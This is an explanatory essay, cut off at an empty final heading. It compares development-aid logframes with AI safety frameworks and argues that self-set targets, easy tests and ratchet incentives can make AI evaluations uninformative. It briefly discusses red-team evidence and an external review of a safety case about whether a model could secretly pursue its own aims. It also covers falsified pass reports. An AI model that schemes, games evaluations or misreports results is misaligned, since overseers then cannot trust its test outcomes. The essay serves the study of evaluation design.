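# How audit and reporting requirements can make AI evaluations uninformative

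## Logframes, AI safety frameworks and audits

Organisations that spend public money, or make products that could harm the public, often have to state in advance what they will be judged by and later report how they did. In development aid, the usual instrument is the logical framework, or logframe, a table that sets out what a project will do, what results it should have and how those results will be checked. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish safety frameworks, which list the severe risks they test their models for, the levels of capability or risk that would call for action, and the action they would then take. Aid agencies have used logframes for more than fifty years and have written a good deal about the results. AI safety frameworks are only a few years old, so the aid record may help show how they could go wrong.

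### The logframe

An invented project shows how the table works. Suppose that a funder pays the health service of a rural district to reduce deaths among newborn babies. Many of these babies die because they do not start breathing at birth and nobody present knows how to help them. The health service proposes to train the nurses in its clinics, and draws up this logframe:

| Level | Statement | Indicator | Target | Assumption |
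|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Fewer newborns in the district die | Deaths in the first 28 days of life per 1,000 live births | A fall from 30 to 24 within five years | The district goes on paying the nurses after the funder leaves |
| Outcome | Clinics give proper care to newborns who are not breathing | Share of these babies who get help within a minute of birth | A rise from 30% to 70% within three years | Most mothers give birth in a clinic and not at home |
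| Outputs | Nurses know how to revive a newborn | Number of nurses who pass a practical examination | 300 nurses within two years | Trained nurses stay in their posts and have working equipment |
| Activities | The health service runs courses in newborn care | Number of courses | 20 courses within 18 months | Clinics can spare their nurses for a week |

The table reads from the bottom up. If the health service runs the courses and clinics can spare their nurses, the nurses will learn the technique. If they learn it, stay in their posts and have equipment, babies will get better care, and so on to the top. *The Logical Framework* (1979), a manual by Practical Concepts Incorporated, the consulting firm that designed the table, treats each step as a hypothesis, with higher steps less certain. The assumptions are the conditions outside the project's control that must hold for one level to lead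 to the next. Planners are supposed to check them before work starts. One of the manual's examples is a rice project that depends on rain. If weather records show that the rains have often failed, the planners can add irrigation, drop the project or expect a smaller harvest, so a lower target can be an honest response to a known risk.

The usual definitions of these terms come from the *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Islamic Development Bank (IsDB). Outputs are the goods, services and new skills that a project produces, and they are within the project team's control. Outcomes are the short-term and medium-term effects of the outputs, and impacts are the wider or longer-term effects of the outcomes. An indicator is something observable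 that people use to track a change, and it is always an approximation. A target is an objective expressed as a value of an indicator, usually a number. An organisation generally sets a target at the start and expects to reach it by a stated time with the resources available.

Practical Concepts Incorporated wanted every target to specify quantity, quality and time as far as possible. In the invented project, these are the 300 nurses, the practical examination and the two years. Without the examination, the health service could meet its target by having 300 people attend, even if they learned nothing. The firm also wanted separate evidence at each level, and said that the lack of it was one of the most common weaknesses in real logframes. Planners would offer a new school building as proof of better education, because buildings are easy to see and education is hard to define. Similarly, 300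 examination passes do not show that any baby got help. Real logframes therefore also have a column for sources of data, such as clinic records or a household survey.

Managers and agencies are held less responsible for results higher up the table. Under the 1979 scheme, a project manager answers for the outputs and has to explain any failure to produce them. For the level above, the manager need only do what a reasonable person would do to bring the result about. ICAI's *DFID’s approach to delivering impact*, a review by the British aid watchdog of what was then the UK's aid department, says that an agency can readily answer for outcomes as well as outputs, but less easily for impact. Impact may not appear until after the project ends, and it also depends on other things, such as incomes, nutrition and war. If deaths among newborns fell in the invented district, a good harvest might be the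 reason. ICAI adds that, for routine management, agencies inevitably rely heavily on monitoring activities and outputs, the two lowest levels of the table.

### Why funders made it compulsory

The logframe, a table for planning and evaluating projects, dates from 1969–70. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had commissioned a study of how it evaluated its projects, and the consultants found three problems. Plans were too vague for anyone to compare results with intentions. Managers justified their projects by the ultimate benefits but did not want to be held accountable for them, because too much lay outside their control, and they ended up accountable for no results at all. Without clear targets, evaluators relied on their own ideas of good and bad, and their findings led to arguments more often than to improvements. Leon Rosenberg and Lawrence Posner, the logframe's main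 designers, borrowed from the management of early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine programme. They hoped that clear objectives would make evaluation a help to the manager and no longer "a club that threatens him".

USAID tried out the logframe in 1970. From 1971 it required one in the papers for every technical assistance project before final approval, according to *The Logical Framework* (MacArthur, 1993). Canada's aid agency decided in 1975 to use the method worldwide, and the British aid ministry made it mandatory in 1985. *Logical Frameworks* (Gasper, 2000) reported that nearly all aid funders had adopted it by then and that most required their partners to use it. USAID's technical note *The Logical Framework* (2012) still listed the Australian, British and Swedish aid agencies and the World Bank among the users.

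Agencies originally insisted on logframes to help evaluators. An evaluator who arrives after five years needs a record of what the planners intended, and MacArthur notes that without a fixed method, planners often described how they would turn money into roads or clinics but left the higher aims unstated. There was also a bureaucratic reason. Gasper cites Cracknell and Rednall, two advisers to the British ministry, who reported that a method of analysis was unlikely to have a wide or lasting effect unless an agency built it into a compulsory routine. The logframe suited such a routine because its instructions were clear and busy senior officials could grasp a whole project from a page or two.

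According to the OECD, USAID developed the logframe to meet a need for greater accountability, transparency and effectiveness. Gasper writes that funders used it to demand accountability from aid recipients and to show politicians and taxpayers that they were accountable themselves. He also warns of "lock-frame", the tendency to stop revising the table once it has been drawn up.

### The AI safety framework

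A safety framework is also built from if-then statements, but they concern harm. Several large AI developers publish one, and some laws now require it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, describes a typical process with two stages. The company first tests whether a model has reached a threshold, which is a stated level of capability or risk. If so, the company must put safeguards in place and then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed with training or release.

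An invented and much simplified framework might address the risk that a person with no scientific training uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon. The threshold is reached if the chatbot would give such a person substantial help beyond what a search engine offers. To test this, the company asks 100 volunteers without laboratory experience to each plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure. Half may use the chatbot and half only a search engine, and biologists mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The company has announced beforehand that it will treat the threshold as reached if the chatbot group makes fewer than half as many serious errors as the other group. The safeguard is a filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens. If the model reaches the threshold, the company will not release it until the filter is in place and specialists have spent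 two weeks trying to get past it.

Some of these parts have counterparts in the logframe. The number of serious errors is an indicator, and the cut-off is a value on that indicator. As in a logframe, the company also relies on assumptions, namely that planning a harmless procedure takes the same abilities as planning a weapon, and that paid volunteers try as hard as a determined attacker would. The Frontier Model Forum questions an assumption of this kind when it asks whether tests of knowledge about pathogens measure the ability to create a weapon or only a general grasp of microbiology. If such an assumption is false, a company can carry out its test exactly as planned and still learn little about the risk. Developers also don't share a format as uniform as the logframe's grid. The Forum reports a lack of technical standards for tests of this sort, which makes their results hard to compare.

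### Evaluations and audits

The word "evaluation" means different things in aid and in AI. In aid it is a judgement on a project as a whole. OECD/IsDB define it as a systematic and objective assessment of the project's design, implementation and results. In AI it usually means one or more tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The study with the 100 volunteers and the attempt to get past the filter are both AI evaluations.

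When a company's own staff run such a test, it is an internal evaluation, and they generally report to the managers whose product they are testing. An outside evaluation brings in people from elsewhere, whose work the Frontier Model Forum divides into three kinds. Outsiders may verify the company's work by repeating the volunteer study, examining whether it measures the right thing, or checking that the company's conclusions follow from the results. They may use their own methods, such as devising a different test or attacking the filter in ways the company had not thought of. Or they may contribute skills the company lacks, as when a biologist helps design the laboratory task. The Forum regards this last kind as more an addition to the company's capacity than a check on its safety claims.

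An external evaluation is not necessarily independent. Under the OECD/IsDB definitions, an evaluation is external if the evaluators come from outside the organisations that fund and run the project. It is independent only if they are free from undue political influence and organisational pressure and have full access to information. If an AI company hires an outside assessor who sees only what the company chooses to show, the evaluation would be external but not independent. In the practice the Frontier Model Forum describes, developers decide when and how much to involve outside assessors, and treat the assessors' work as a complement to their own.

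An audit assesses the organisation more than the model or the project. OECD/IsDB define it as an independent, systematic and objective assessment used to document and improve an organisation's risk management, control and governance processes. An internal unit that reports to management or a separate body may carry it out. A regularity audit checks compliance with laws and rules, while a performance audit assesses relevance, efficiency and effectiveness. In the health project, a regularity auditor would check that the 20 courses took place and that the money went where the accounts show, while an evaluator would assess whether the courses saved any babies.

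The corresponding audit of the AI company would check whether staff ran the volunteer study before the release, whether the responsible executive saw the results and whether the filter was switched on. An auditor who checked only these points could give a clean report to a company whose study was badly designed. The Frontier Model Forum treats audits as a separate subject and excludes them, along with regulatory compliance checks, from its account of outside assessment.

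### A level to reach and a level that triggers duties

Under both systems, an organisation has a large say in the wording of the written criteria others will judge it by. An AI company writes its own safety framework. A logframe usually needs a funder's approval, but it also reflects its writer's position. MacArthur observes that no logframe can be neutral, because a donor, a government and a group of farmers would each list different objectives and assumptions. Both systems may therefore invite modest promises. In the invented logframe, training 300 nurses in two years looks like a serious commitment, but if the health service was already training 150 a year, it would very probably meet the target whether or not newborns were any safer. A reader could not tell from the table whether this was the case, because it gives no starting figure for nurses trained.

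An aid target is a level to reach, whereas an AI threshold is usually a level that triggers duties when a model reaches it. A health service with a target of 300 nurses benefits from reaching it, but a company whose model reaches the threshold for biological weapons faces extra work and expense, and perhaps a delayed release. A health service that wanted to be sure of a good report would therefore set its target low, while an AI company with the same aim would set its threshold high or choose a test that was unlikely to show that the model had reached it.

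The contrast is only partial, because safety frameworks also contain promises like those in aid logframes. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company is then in much the same position as the health service, because it has to meet a target that it helps set.

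## When passing a test tells you little

A company that helps set its own target can choose a demanding one or one it would meet anyway, and the announcement of a pass looks the same in either case. To tell the difference, a reader needs to know how likely a safe model would be to pass the test and how likely an unsafe model would be. A pass is good evidence of safety if a safe model is much more likely to pass, but it is almost no evidence if the two chances are nearly equal, even if the test was expensive.

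A test is informative if its result should noticeably change a reasonable observer's estimate of whether the model is safe. A target is easy if the organisation would very probably meet it whether or not the thing people care about is true. The target of 300 trained nurses is easy if the health service was already training nurses at that rate.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising an estimate when new evidence comes in. Applied to a test, it gives the chance that a model is unsafe after it has passed, which is the share of unsafe models among all the models that pass:

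P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ [P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) + P(pass | safe) × P(safe)]

Here P means "the probability of" and the upright bar means "given". P(unsafe) is the prior, the observer's estimate before the test.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe, so the prior probability that a model is unsafe is 20%. If 99% of safe models and 95% of unsafe models pass Test A, then 792 safe and 190 unsafe models pass. About 19% of those 982 models are unsafe, so a pass lowers the estimate by less than one percentage point. If 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe models pass Test B, then 720 safe and 60 unsafe models pass, and about 8% of those 780 models are unsafe.

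A shorter way to do this calculation is to use the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a result if the model is unsafe divided by the chance of the same result if it is safe. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result provides no evidence. The prior odds here are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A pass on Test A has a ratio of 0.96, which lowers the odds only to 0.24, while a pass on Test B has a ratio of one third, which lowers them to about 0.08.

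A fail on Test A would raise the estimated chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to 56%, because only 10 unsafe and 8 safe models fail it. But fails are rare, and anyone deciding whether to run the test has to weigh each possible result by its probability. Expected information does this. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss and zero bits means certainty. If the chance that a model is unsafe is p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), or 0.72 bits when p is 20%. After a pass on Test B, 0.39 bits remain. After a fail, 0.95 bits remain, because the observer is now less sure than before. Passes make up 78% of results and fails 22%, so on average 0.51 bits remain and Test B removes about 0.21. Test A removes about 0.008 bits on average, roughly one hundredth of the initial uncertainty.

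Making a test harder does not necessarily help. Only 5% of safe models and 1% of unsafe models pass Test C, so failing it raises the estimated probability that a model is unsafe only from 20% to 21%.

| Test | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Chance of being unsafe after a pass | Chance of being unsafe after a fail | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 95% | 19% | 56% | 0.008 bits |
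| B | 90% | 30% | 8% | 64% | 0.21 bits |
| C | 5% | 1% | 5% | 21% | 0.006 bits |

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a related idea, severe testing. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises it, a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have found a flaw if there was one. Test C meets that standard, so passing it would count somewhat in a model's favour. But only 42 models in 1,000 would pass, and an observer would learn almost nothing about the other 958.

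Real risks are a matter of degree, but all three tests treat safety as yes-or-no. This simplification is common in practice. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that 79% reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates, ignoring how severe a failure would be.

### The same result can be strong or weak evidence

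How informative a result is also depends on how rare the fault is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. In one example, a model gets through 520 hostile prompts without a harmful answer. If an unsafe model would answer harmfully once in 100 prompts and an acceptable one once in 200, the clean result is strong evidence, and an observer who thought the model 20% likely to be unsafe should lower that to about 2%. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, an unsafe model is 0.77 times as likely as an acceptable one to produce the clean result, and the observer should only come down to about 16%. So a set of prompts that works well for common faults may be close to useless for rare ones, which include some of the worst.

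Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a long list of prompts. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a team carries out an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that attack fails once, the failure is about as much evidence that the model is acceptable as a clean result on 4,400 prompts at the rarer rates. But if an attack succeeds against 90% of both kinds, its failure provides no evidence either way. Companies that report only how often their attacks succeed against models known to be dangerous therefore leave out the success rate against acceptable models, which readers also need.

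In practice, nobody can look these figures up. For unsafe models, Kaur proposes a positive control, a reference model that testers know has the dangerous ability. A test that misses that model would probably miss others. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The figure for acceptable models is harder to get, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

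Some reviewers have concluded that exact numbers are not worth giving. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model was not reliably stealthy on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the broad claim that it lacked the stealth to do harm in real use. They published no likelihood ratios, because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. The main disputes were also about whether the tasks measured the right thing, which calculating ratios could not settle. Leaving the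 ratios out seems sensible, because the arithmetic shows which question to ask of a test, and a rough answer is often enough to recognise one like Test A.

### Goodhart's law

People often put uninformative targets down to Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the effect more exactly: optimising for a measure destroys the statistical link between the measure and the goal. They describe four ways this can happen, and the practical examination for nurses could suffer from all of them:

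- A funder that rewards the clinic with the best results partly rewards luck, because the top scorer is probably both good and lucky.
- Higher marks may go with better care over the usual range of marks, but not in a clinic that drills its nurses for the examination all year and neglects its patients.
- The health service may teach examination technique, which raises marks without improving the skill that marks used to reflect.
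- Clinics with aims of their own, such as keeping their funding, may look for ways to raise marks that the funder did not foresee.

In each case the examination was a reasonable measure to begin with, whereas an easy target may have been uninformative from the first day, even if nobody optimised for it. The difference shows in the pass rates. Suppose developers adjust their models to Test B until 95% of safe models and 85% of unsafe models pass. A pass originally lowered the estimated chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to 8%, but now lowers it only to 18%. The remedy in that case is to replace or vary the test, whereas fixing a target that was always easy requires a better idea of what to measure.

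AI benchmarks look vulnerable to this because 81% of those that Yu and colleagues reviewed cover only risks their designers had defined in advance, and developers can prepare for a fixed list. But the popular version of Goodhart's law is too sweeping. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows mathematically that the damage depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. In its example of harmful over-optimisation, very large gaps are not especially rare.

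### False reports

A company might also fail a test and report a pass. Manheim and Garrabrant treat a teacher who changes her pupils' marks as another case of Goodhart's law, because the marks no longer measure learning. When planning an audit, it is better to treat falsification separately. If half of the unsafe models that failed Test B were recorded as passes, a reported pass would lower the estimate only to about 15%. An auditor who compared the report with the raw results could discover this and restore the test's value, but would find nothing wrong with an honest report of a pass on Test A.

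### Two meanings of "conservative"

Some thresholds are deliberately easy to reach. In the invented volunteer study, the threshold is half as many serious errors with the chatbot as without it. A more careful company might set it at nine-tenths as many. Nearly any useful chatbot would reach that, so reaching it would be poor evidence of danger, much like a fail on Test C. The company would accept many false alarms so that its safeguards were ready before they were needed.

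The company would probably call this threshold conservative. A health service might also call its target of 300 nurses conservative, meaning that it was sure to reach it. The company is being cautious on behalf of the public, while the health service is protecting itself from a bad report. An AI company that wanted to protect itself like this would move its cut-off the other way, to a quarter as many errors, and could also call that conservative, because it would raise the alarm only on solid evidence. Readers of a safety framework therefore have to ask who is worse off if the threshold is in the wrong place. If it triggers too early, the company pays for safeguards it did not need, but if it triggers too late, the public faces a danger that nobody has acted on.

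The case for early triggers depends on how much worse an unsafe release may be than a needless delay. Under Kaur's rule, a company should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than the harm from a needless delay divided by the harm from releasing an unsafe model. If an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay, the odds must be no higher than 1 to 100. A pass on Test B leaves an 8% chance that the model is unsafe, so the company should still hold it back, even though the test was informative. Passing three independent tests as good as Test B would be just enough to justify release, but with tests like Test A it would take 79 passes.

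### Minimum standards that nearly everyone meets

A high pass rate does not prove that a standard is easy. Suppose every safe model would meet a safety standard, but only one unsafe model in ten would. If developers who expect to fail repair their models or keep them off the market, only safe models are tested, and all of them pass. The published results would be the same for a standard that no model could fail.

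Mehay and Pacula (1999), in *The Effectiveness of Workplace Drug Prevention Policies*, found a deterrent effect of this kind in the US military, which combined random drug tests with a zero-tolerance policy. A test that deters people from taking drugs will produce more clean results, and each one will be less surprising. The test's value lies in the drug use it prevents, which doesn't appear in the results.

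Such a standard is not an easy target under the definition above, because an unsafe model would very probably fail if submitted. An inspector cannot confirm this from the pass rate among submitted models, but could use a positive control, which means testing a model with a known fault to see whether it fails. If 95% of faulty models would pass, the test would deter no one, and the defence fails.

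Whether a standard deters also depends on who sets the level. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, model sellers who choose their own tests and can hide a bad result by claiming to have none. The sellers settle on pass-or-fail tests that are too easy. If a regulator imposed a higher minimum, products that had only just passed would fail, and prices would reflect quality better. Buyers can't always rely on an outside certifier either. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that a monopoly certifier may do best by disclosing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, although competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Even a standard that keeps bad products out may not be worth having. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, concludes that minimum quality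 standards may or may not benefit society.

Car roof tests show how a standard can remain useful after a rating stops being informative. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which tests cars in the United States, began rating roofs in 2009. For a good rating, a roof had to withstand at least four times the vehicle's weight before it gave way by five inches. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, it stopped rating roofs in 2022 because virtually all vehicles were earning good ratings and a new federal standard made similar demands. Buyers no longer learned anything from the rating, but a maker who wanted to save money on roofs still had to meet the federal standard.

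### Tests that wear out

When IIHS began its side-impact test in 2003, only about one vehicle in five earned a good rating, and nearly all the others were rated poor. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of those rated poor. Manufacturers have since added side airbags and strengthened their cars, and nearly all current designs earn a good rating on the original test.

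That test became uninformative largely because it succeeded. If only 1% of cars were still unsafe, an observer would start with 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether a given car was safe, and no test could remove more than that. But people were still dying in side crashes, mostly in impacts more severe than the test, so there was more to learn. In 2021 IIHS introduced a test with a heavier barrier and a higher speed, which together raised the crash energy by 82%.

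The IIHS test of crashes at the front corner on the driver's side, introduced in 2012, is closer to an example of Goodhart's law. Most vehicles soon did well, but IIHS found that the improvements did not always carry over to the passenger's side, and it began rating that side too in 2017. A good rating on the original test was evidence about how well a car protected its driver, but it was weaker evidence about the car as a whole than a buyer might have supposed.

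AI models can also outgrow a test by becoming more capable, which is less reassuring and has already happened with several real tests. When the company first runs its volunteer study, most chatbots may help little, and a model that stays below the threshold is probably not dangerous. A few years later, every new chatbot may halve the number of errors. The company then knows the result before it runs the study, and can no longer use it to distinguish a model that would help to make a weapon from one that is only good at planning laboratory work.

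Such a test was once informative, but only for a particular set of models at a particular time, so its value has to be judged again as models change. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for audits of AI companies, whose conclusions they think can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

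## Why an organisation under review picks targets it will meet

A company that could choose between Test A and Test B would have good reason to choose Test A, because nearly every model passes it. The Springfield Centre, a consultancy that works on aid projects, complains in an essay that aid funders give contractors a similar choice. Contractors often have a great deal of say in the logframe, the table of goals and indicators that funders will judge them by. The Centre compares this to asking students what the pass mark for their exam should be.

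Students who set their own pass mark would not necessarily set a low one. They might choose a high mark if employers took notice of it. The argument that organisations will choose easy targets therefore needs more than the comparison with students, and it has five premises:

1. The organisation influences its own target.
2. Missing the target costs the organisation more than exceeding it pays.
3. The overseer (the funder, regulator or auditor who reviews the results) checks whether the organisation met the target, but not how difficult the target was.
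4. Doing well raises the next target.
5. The overseer also benefits from a pass.

Under these conditions, an organisation that looks after its own interests will choose a target it is almost sure to meet, and the overseer will have little reason to object. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The Springfield Centre thinks most contractors want to do good development work but, as businesses, cannot afford to risk a large part of their income.

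### Three targets and what they pay

Suppose the health service in the invented district can choose which row of its logframe the funder will judge it on. It has a 95% chance of training 300 nurses, a 70% chance of getting prompt help to 70% of the newborns who need it, and a 40% chance of reducing deaths to 24 per 1,000. If p is the chance of meeting a target, the expected payoff is p times the reward for meeting it, minus (1 − p) times the penalty for missing it. The table gives the payoffs in arbitrary units. "Equal rewards" means 10 for meeting any target, and "rising rewards" means 10, 30 and 60 for the three targets in that order.

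| Target | Chance of meeting it | Equal rewards, a miss costs 40 | Equal rewards, a miss costs 5 | Rising rewards, a miss costs 40 | Rising rewards, a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trained nurses | 0.95 | 7.5 | 9.25 | 7.5 | 9.25 |
| Prompt help for 70% of newborns | 0.7 | −5 | 5.5 | 9 | 19.5 |
| 24 deaths per 1,000 | 0.4 | −20 | 1 | 0 | 21 |

The health service should promise to train nurses if the rewards are equal and the penalty for a miss is 40, because it would lose on average by promising anything else. If the rewards are rising and the penalty is 5, it should promise fewer deaths.

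The middle columns separate the effect of the rewards from that of the penalty. When every target earns the same reward, training nurses is the best choice at either penalty, and would be even with no penalty. A heavier penalty raises the reward needed to make an ambitious target worth choosing. To be worth as much as training nurses, the target for deaths would need a reward of about 79 if the penalty for a miss were 40, but only about 31 if it were 5.

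In *Aiming at the Wrong Targets*, Buch, Buntaine and Parks (2015) reason similarly that governments borrowing from the World Bank will pick the easier of two targets unless the harder one brings a much larger reward. The Soviet government faced the same problem with its factory managers. Weitzman explains in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* that a manager on an ordinary bonus would try to persuade superiors that the factory could produce little, to get a lower target. A Soviet reform tried to encourage more ambitious plans by basing the bonus on the target itself as well as on how far the factory fulfilled it.

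A good organisation might be confident of meeting a demanding target, so a target that an organisation will probably meet is not always easy. But the same payoffs also favour tests that unsafe models pass. Suppose most unsafe models pass Test A and fail Test B, and a company thinks its model is 80% likely to be safe. The company has a 98% chance of passing Test A and a 78% chance of passing Test B. If a pass is worth 10 to the company and a fail is worth −40, the expected value is about 9 for Test A and about −1 for Test B. Even a company that knew its model was safe would prefer Test A, with an expected value of 9.5 rather than 5, because one safe model in ten fails Test B. An outsider therefore can't take the choice of Test A as a sign that the company has something to hide.

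### Who knows what is achievable

Many organisations do not set their own targets. Funders have to approve logframes, and a regulator could fix a threshold by law. In the Soviet Union, planners were formally in charge, but managers still had influence because they knew more about what their factories could do.

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models this advantage. A firm is either productive or unproductive, and only the firm knows which. The planner has to offer terms that an unproductive firm would accept, and a productive firm makes a profit on those terms. This profit is larger when the planner thinks the firm is more likely to be unproductive, so a productive firm wants to pass for an unproductive one. An AI company is in a similar position if a regulator has to ask it which tests are feasible.

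An overseer who can compare the organisation with its rivals depends less on what the organisation says. If a neighbouring district trains 400 nurses on the same budget, the funder will see that 300 is a modest promise. But rivals may share an interest in keeping expectations low. Bhaskar (2014), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, cites studies of factories where workers agreed to limit their output and punished colleagues who produced more. Competing AI companies could reach a similar understanding, even without discussing it, if a strict test adopted by one was likely to become a requirement for all.

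### Ambition and risk

An organisation may also want a reputation for ambition. A charity that promises to save lives may attract more donors than one that promises to hold courses, and an AI company with a strict threshold may find it easier to hire researchers who worry about the risks. These benefits work like the rising rewards in the table, and if they are large enough, the argument that an organisation will pick targets it will meet no longer holds.

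But an organisation can often get them without taking on a hard target. The health service can list fewer deaths as its goal in the top row of its logframe, where donors will see it, and ask the funder to judge it on the number of nurses. An AI company can announce a general aim of preventing catastrophe and commit only to running certain tests.

The Springfield Centre argues that contractors whose payment depends on their targets have an incentive to choose targets entirely within their own control. Such targets may suit a postal service or a production line, but not a project that tries to change how a whole market works, because much of the result depends on other people. In the invented logframe, this incentive would lead the health service towards the two lowest rows, courses and trained nurses. The essay is an opinion piece without data, though it reports a conversation in which someone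 admitted that a course of action was right but saw no reason to take it, because "it doesn't count against our logframe".

### Rewarding the part that can be measured

That remark fits an economic theory. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask what happens when an employer can measure only some of what it wants from an employee. They begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. The critics preferred a fixed wage.

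Holmstrom and Milgrom show when the critics would be right, using the example of a builder who is renovating a house. The client can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The builder spends t₁ hours on the unmeasured side of the job and t₂ hours on the measured side. The client pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured performance. The model also assumes that:

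- an hour costs the builder the same effort on either side, so only the total t₁ + t₂ matters to the builder's costs;
- the builder is content to work up to some number of hours without extra pay;
- the job is worthless to the client if the unmeasured side gets no attention at all.

If α is above zero, only hours on the measured side earn money, although hours on either side take the same effort. The builder therefore spends no time on the unmeasured side (t₁ = 0), and the client gets a worthless job. If α is below zero, the builder neglects the measured side. If α is exactly zero, the builder works the hours that need no extra pay and has no preference about how to divide them, so the client can ask for a sensible mixture. The best contract of this form is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

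The result depends on the two sides of the job competing for the builder's time. In a more general version of the model, doing one task can make another easier. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach children to think, a reward for test scores would improve both, and the employer should pay a larger one. The builder in the model also cannot choose the measures, so the model does not explain why an organisation would propose an easy target. It does explain what may happen to whatever the target leaves out. A funder that checks only the number of trained nurses gives the health service a reason to take staff away from supervising the clinics where the nurses have to use what they learned.

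Professional pride may not be enough to keep people's effort on work that goes unchecked. Many people who train nurses care about newborn babies and want to do the job well whatever the funder checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom include something like this motivation in their model, because a fixed wage could not work if people made no effort without extra pay. In the renovation example, though, any reward for finishing on time is enough to draw the builder's effort away from the rest of the job.

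Pride also affects how well people work more than it affects which targets they set. A devoted health service might train its 300 nurses and then spend months supervising clinics, but leave the supervision out of its targets, because including it would bring no extra reward and would add a risk of failure. The babies would be better off, but readers of the report would learn only that the service had trained 300 nurses, which a careless service could also have done. Pride is therefore a good reason to doubt that easy targets always mean poor work, but a weaker reason to expect organisations to choose informative targets.

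### When success makes the next target harder

An organisation that beats its target may get a harder one next time, which gives it a reason to hold back. Economists call this temptation the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance in setting future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning.

Suppose a funder pays the health service £100 for each nurse it trains above an annual target of 300, and deducts £100 for each nurse below it. If the health service trains 320, it earns £2,000. The funder then concludes that 300 was too low and permanently raises the target to 315. The health service now receives £1,500 a year less for the same work, and by the end of the third year it is £1,000 worse off than if it had stopped at 300 in the first. A manager who expected to leave after the first year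 would still train the extra nurses, but one who planned to stay might stop at 300.

Weitzman's model covers many periods, with some uncertainty about results, and includes an explicit rule for revising the target. The enterprise weighs its reward now against harder targets later. Freixas and colleagues point out that this assumes a planner who commits in advance to a way of revising targets, which planners seldom do. In their two-period model, the planner can use whatever it learns in the first period to set new terms in the second. A productive firm may therefore hide its ability. To get the firm to reveal it, the planner may have to offer terms that would be too generous if there were only one period.

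Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. The ratchet effect was substantial without competition in the labour market, but almost disappeared with it. Workers have less to fear from an employer who demands more if their proven record can get them a job elsewhere. Aid contractors with several possible funders may be partly protected in this way, but a company can't easily move to another regulator.

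The evidence from managers fits the theory less well. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) studied senior managers' targets using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Targets rose after a good year, as the theory predicts, but managers who had done well tended to find their next target less difficult. This tendency was stronger where successful managers had more private information about future performance, and where their firms could more credibly make long-term commitments. On this evidence, they reject the ratchet effect for these managers.

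This is a serious objection to the claim that success brings harder targets, but it gives little reassurance to people who rely on the targets for information. If a target rises by 5% while the manager's ability to meet it rises by 10%, the published figures look more ambitious although the target has become easier. Targets could therefore become easier even without a ratchet, and an outsider who saw only the numbers might mistake this for progress. However, the evidence relies on managers' own perception of difficulty, and managers in large firms may behave differently from aid contractors or AI companies.

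### Why readers and certifiers may not demand more

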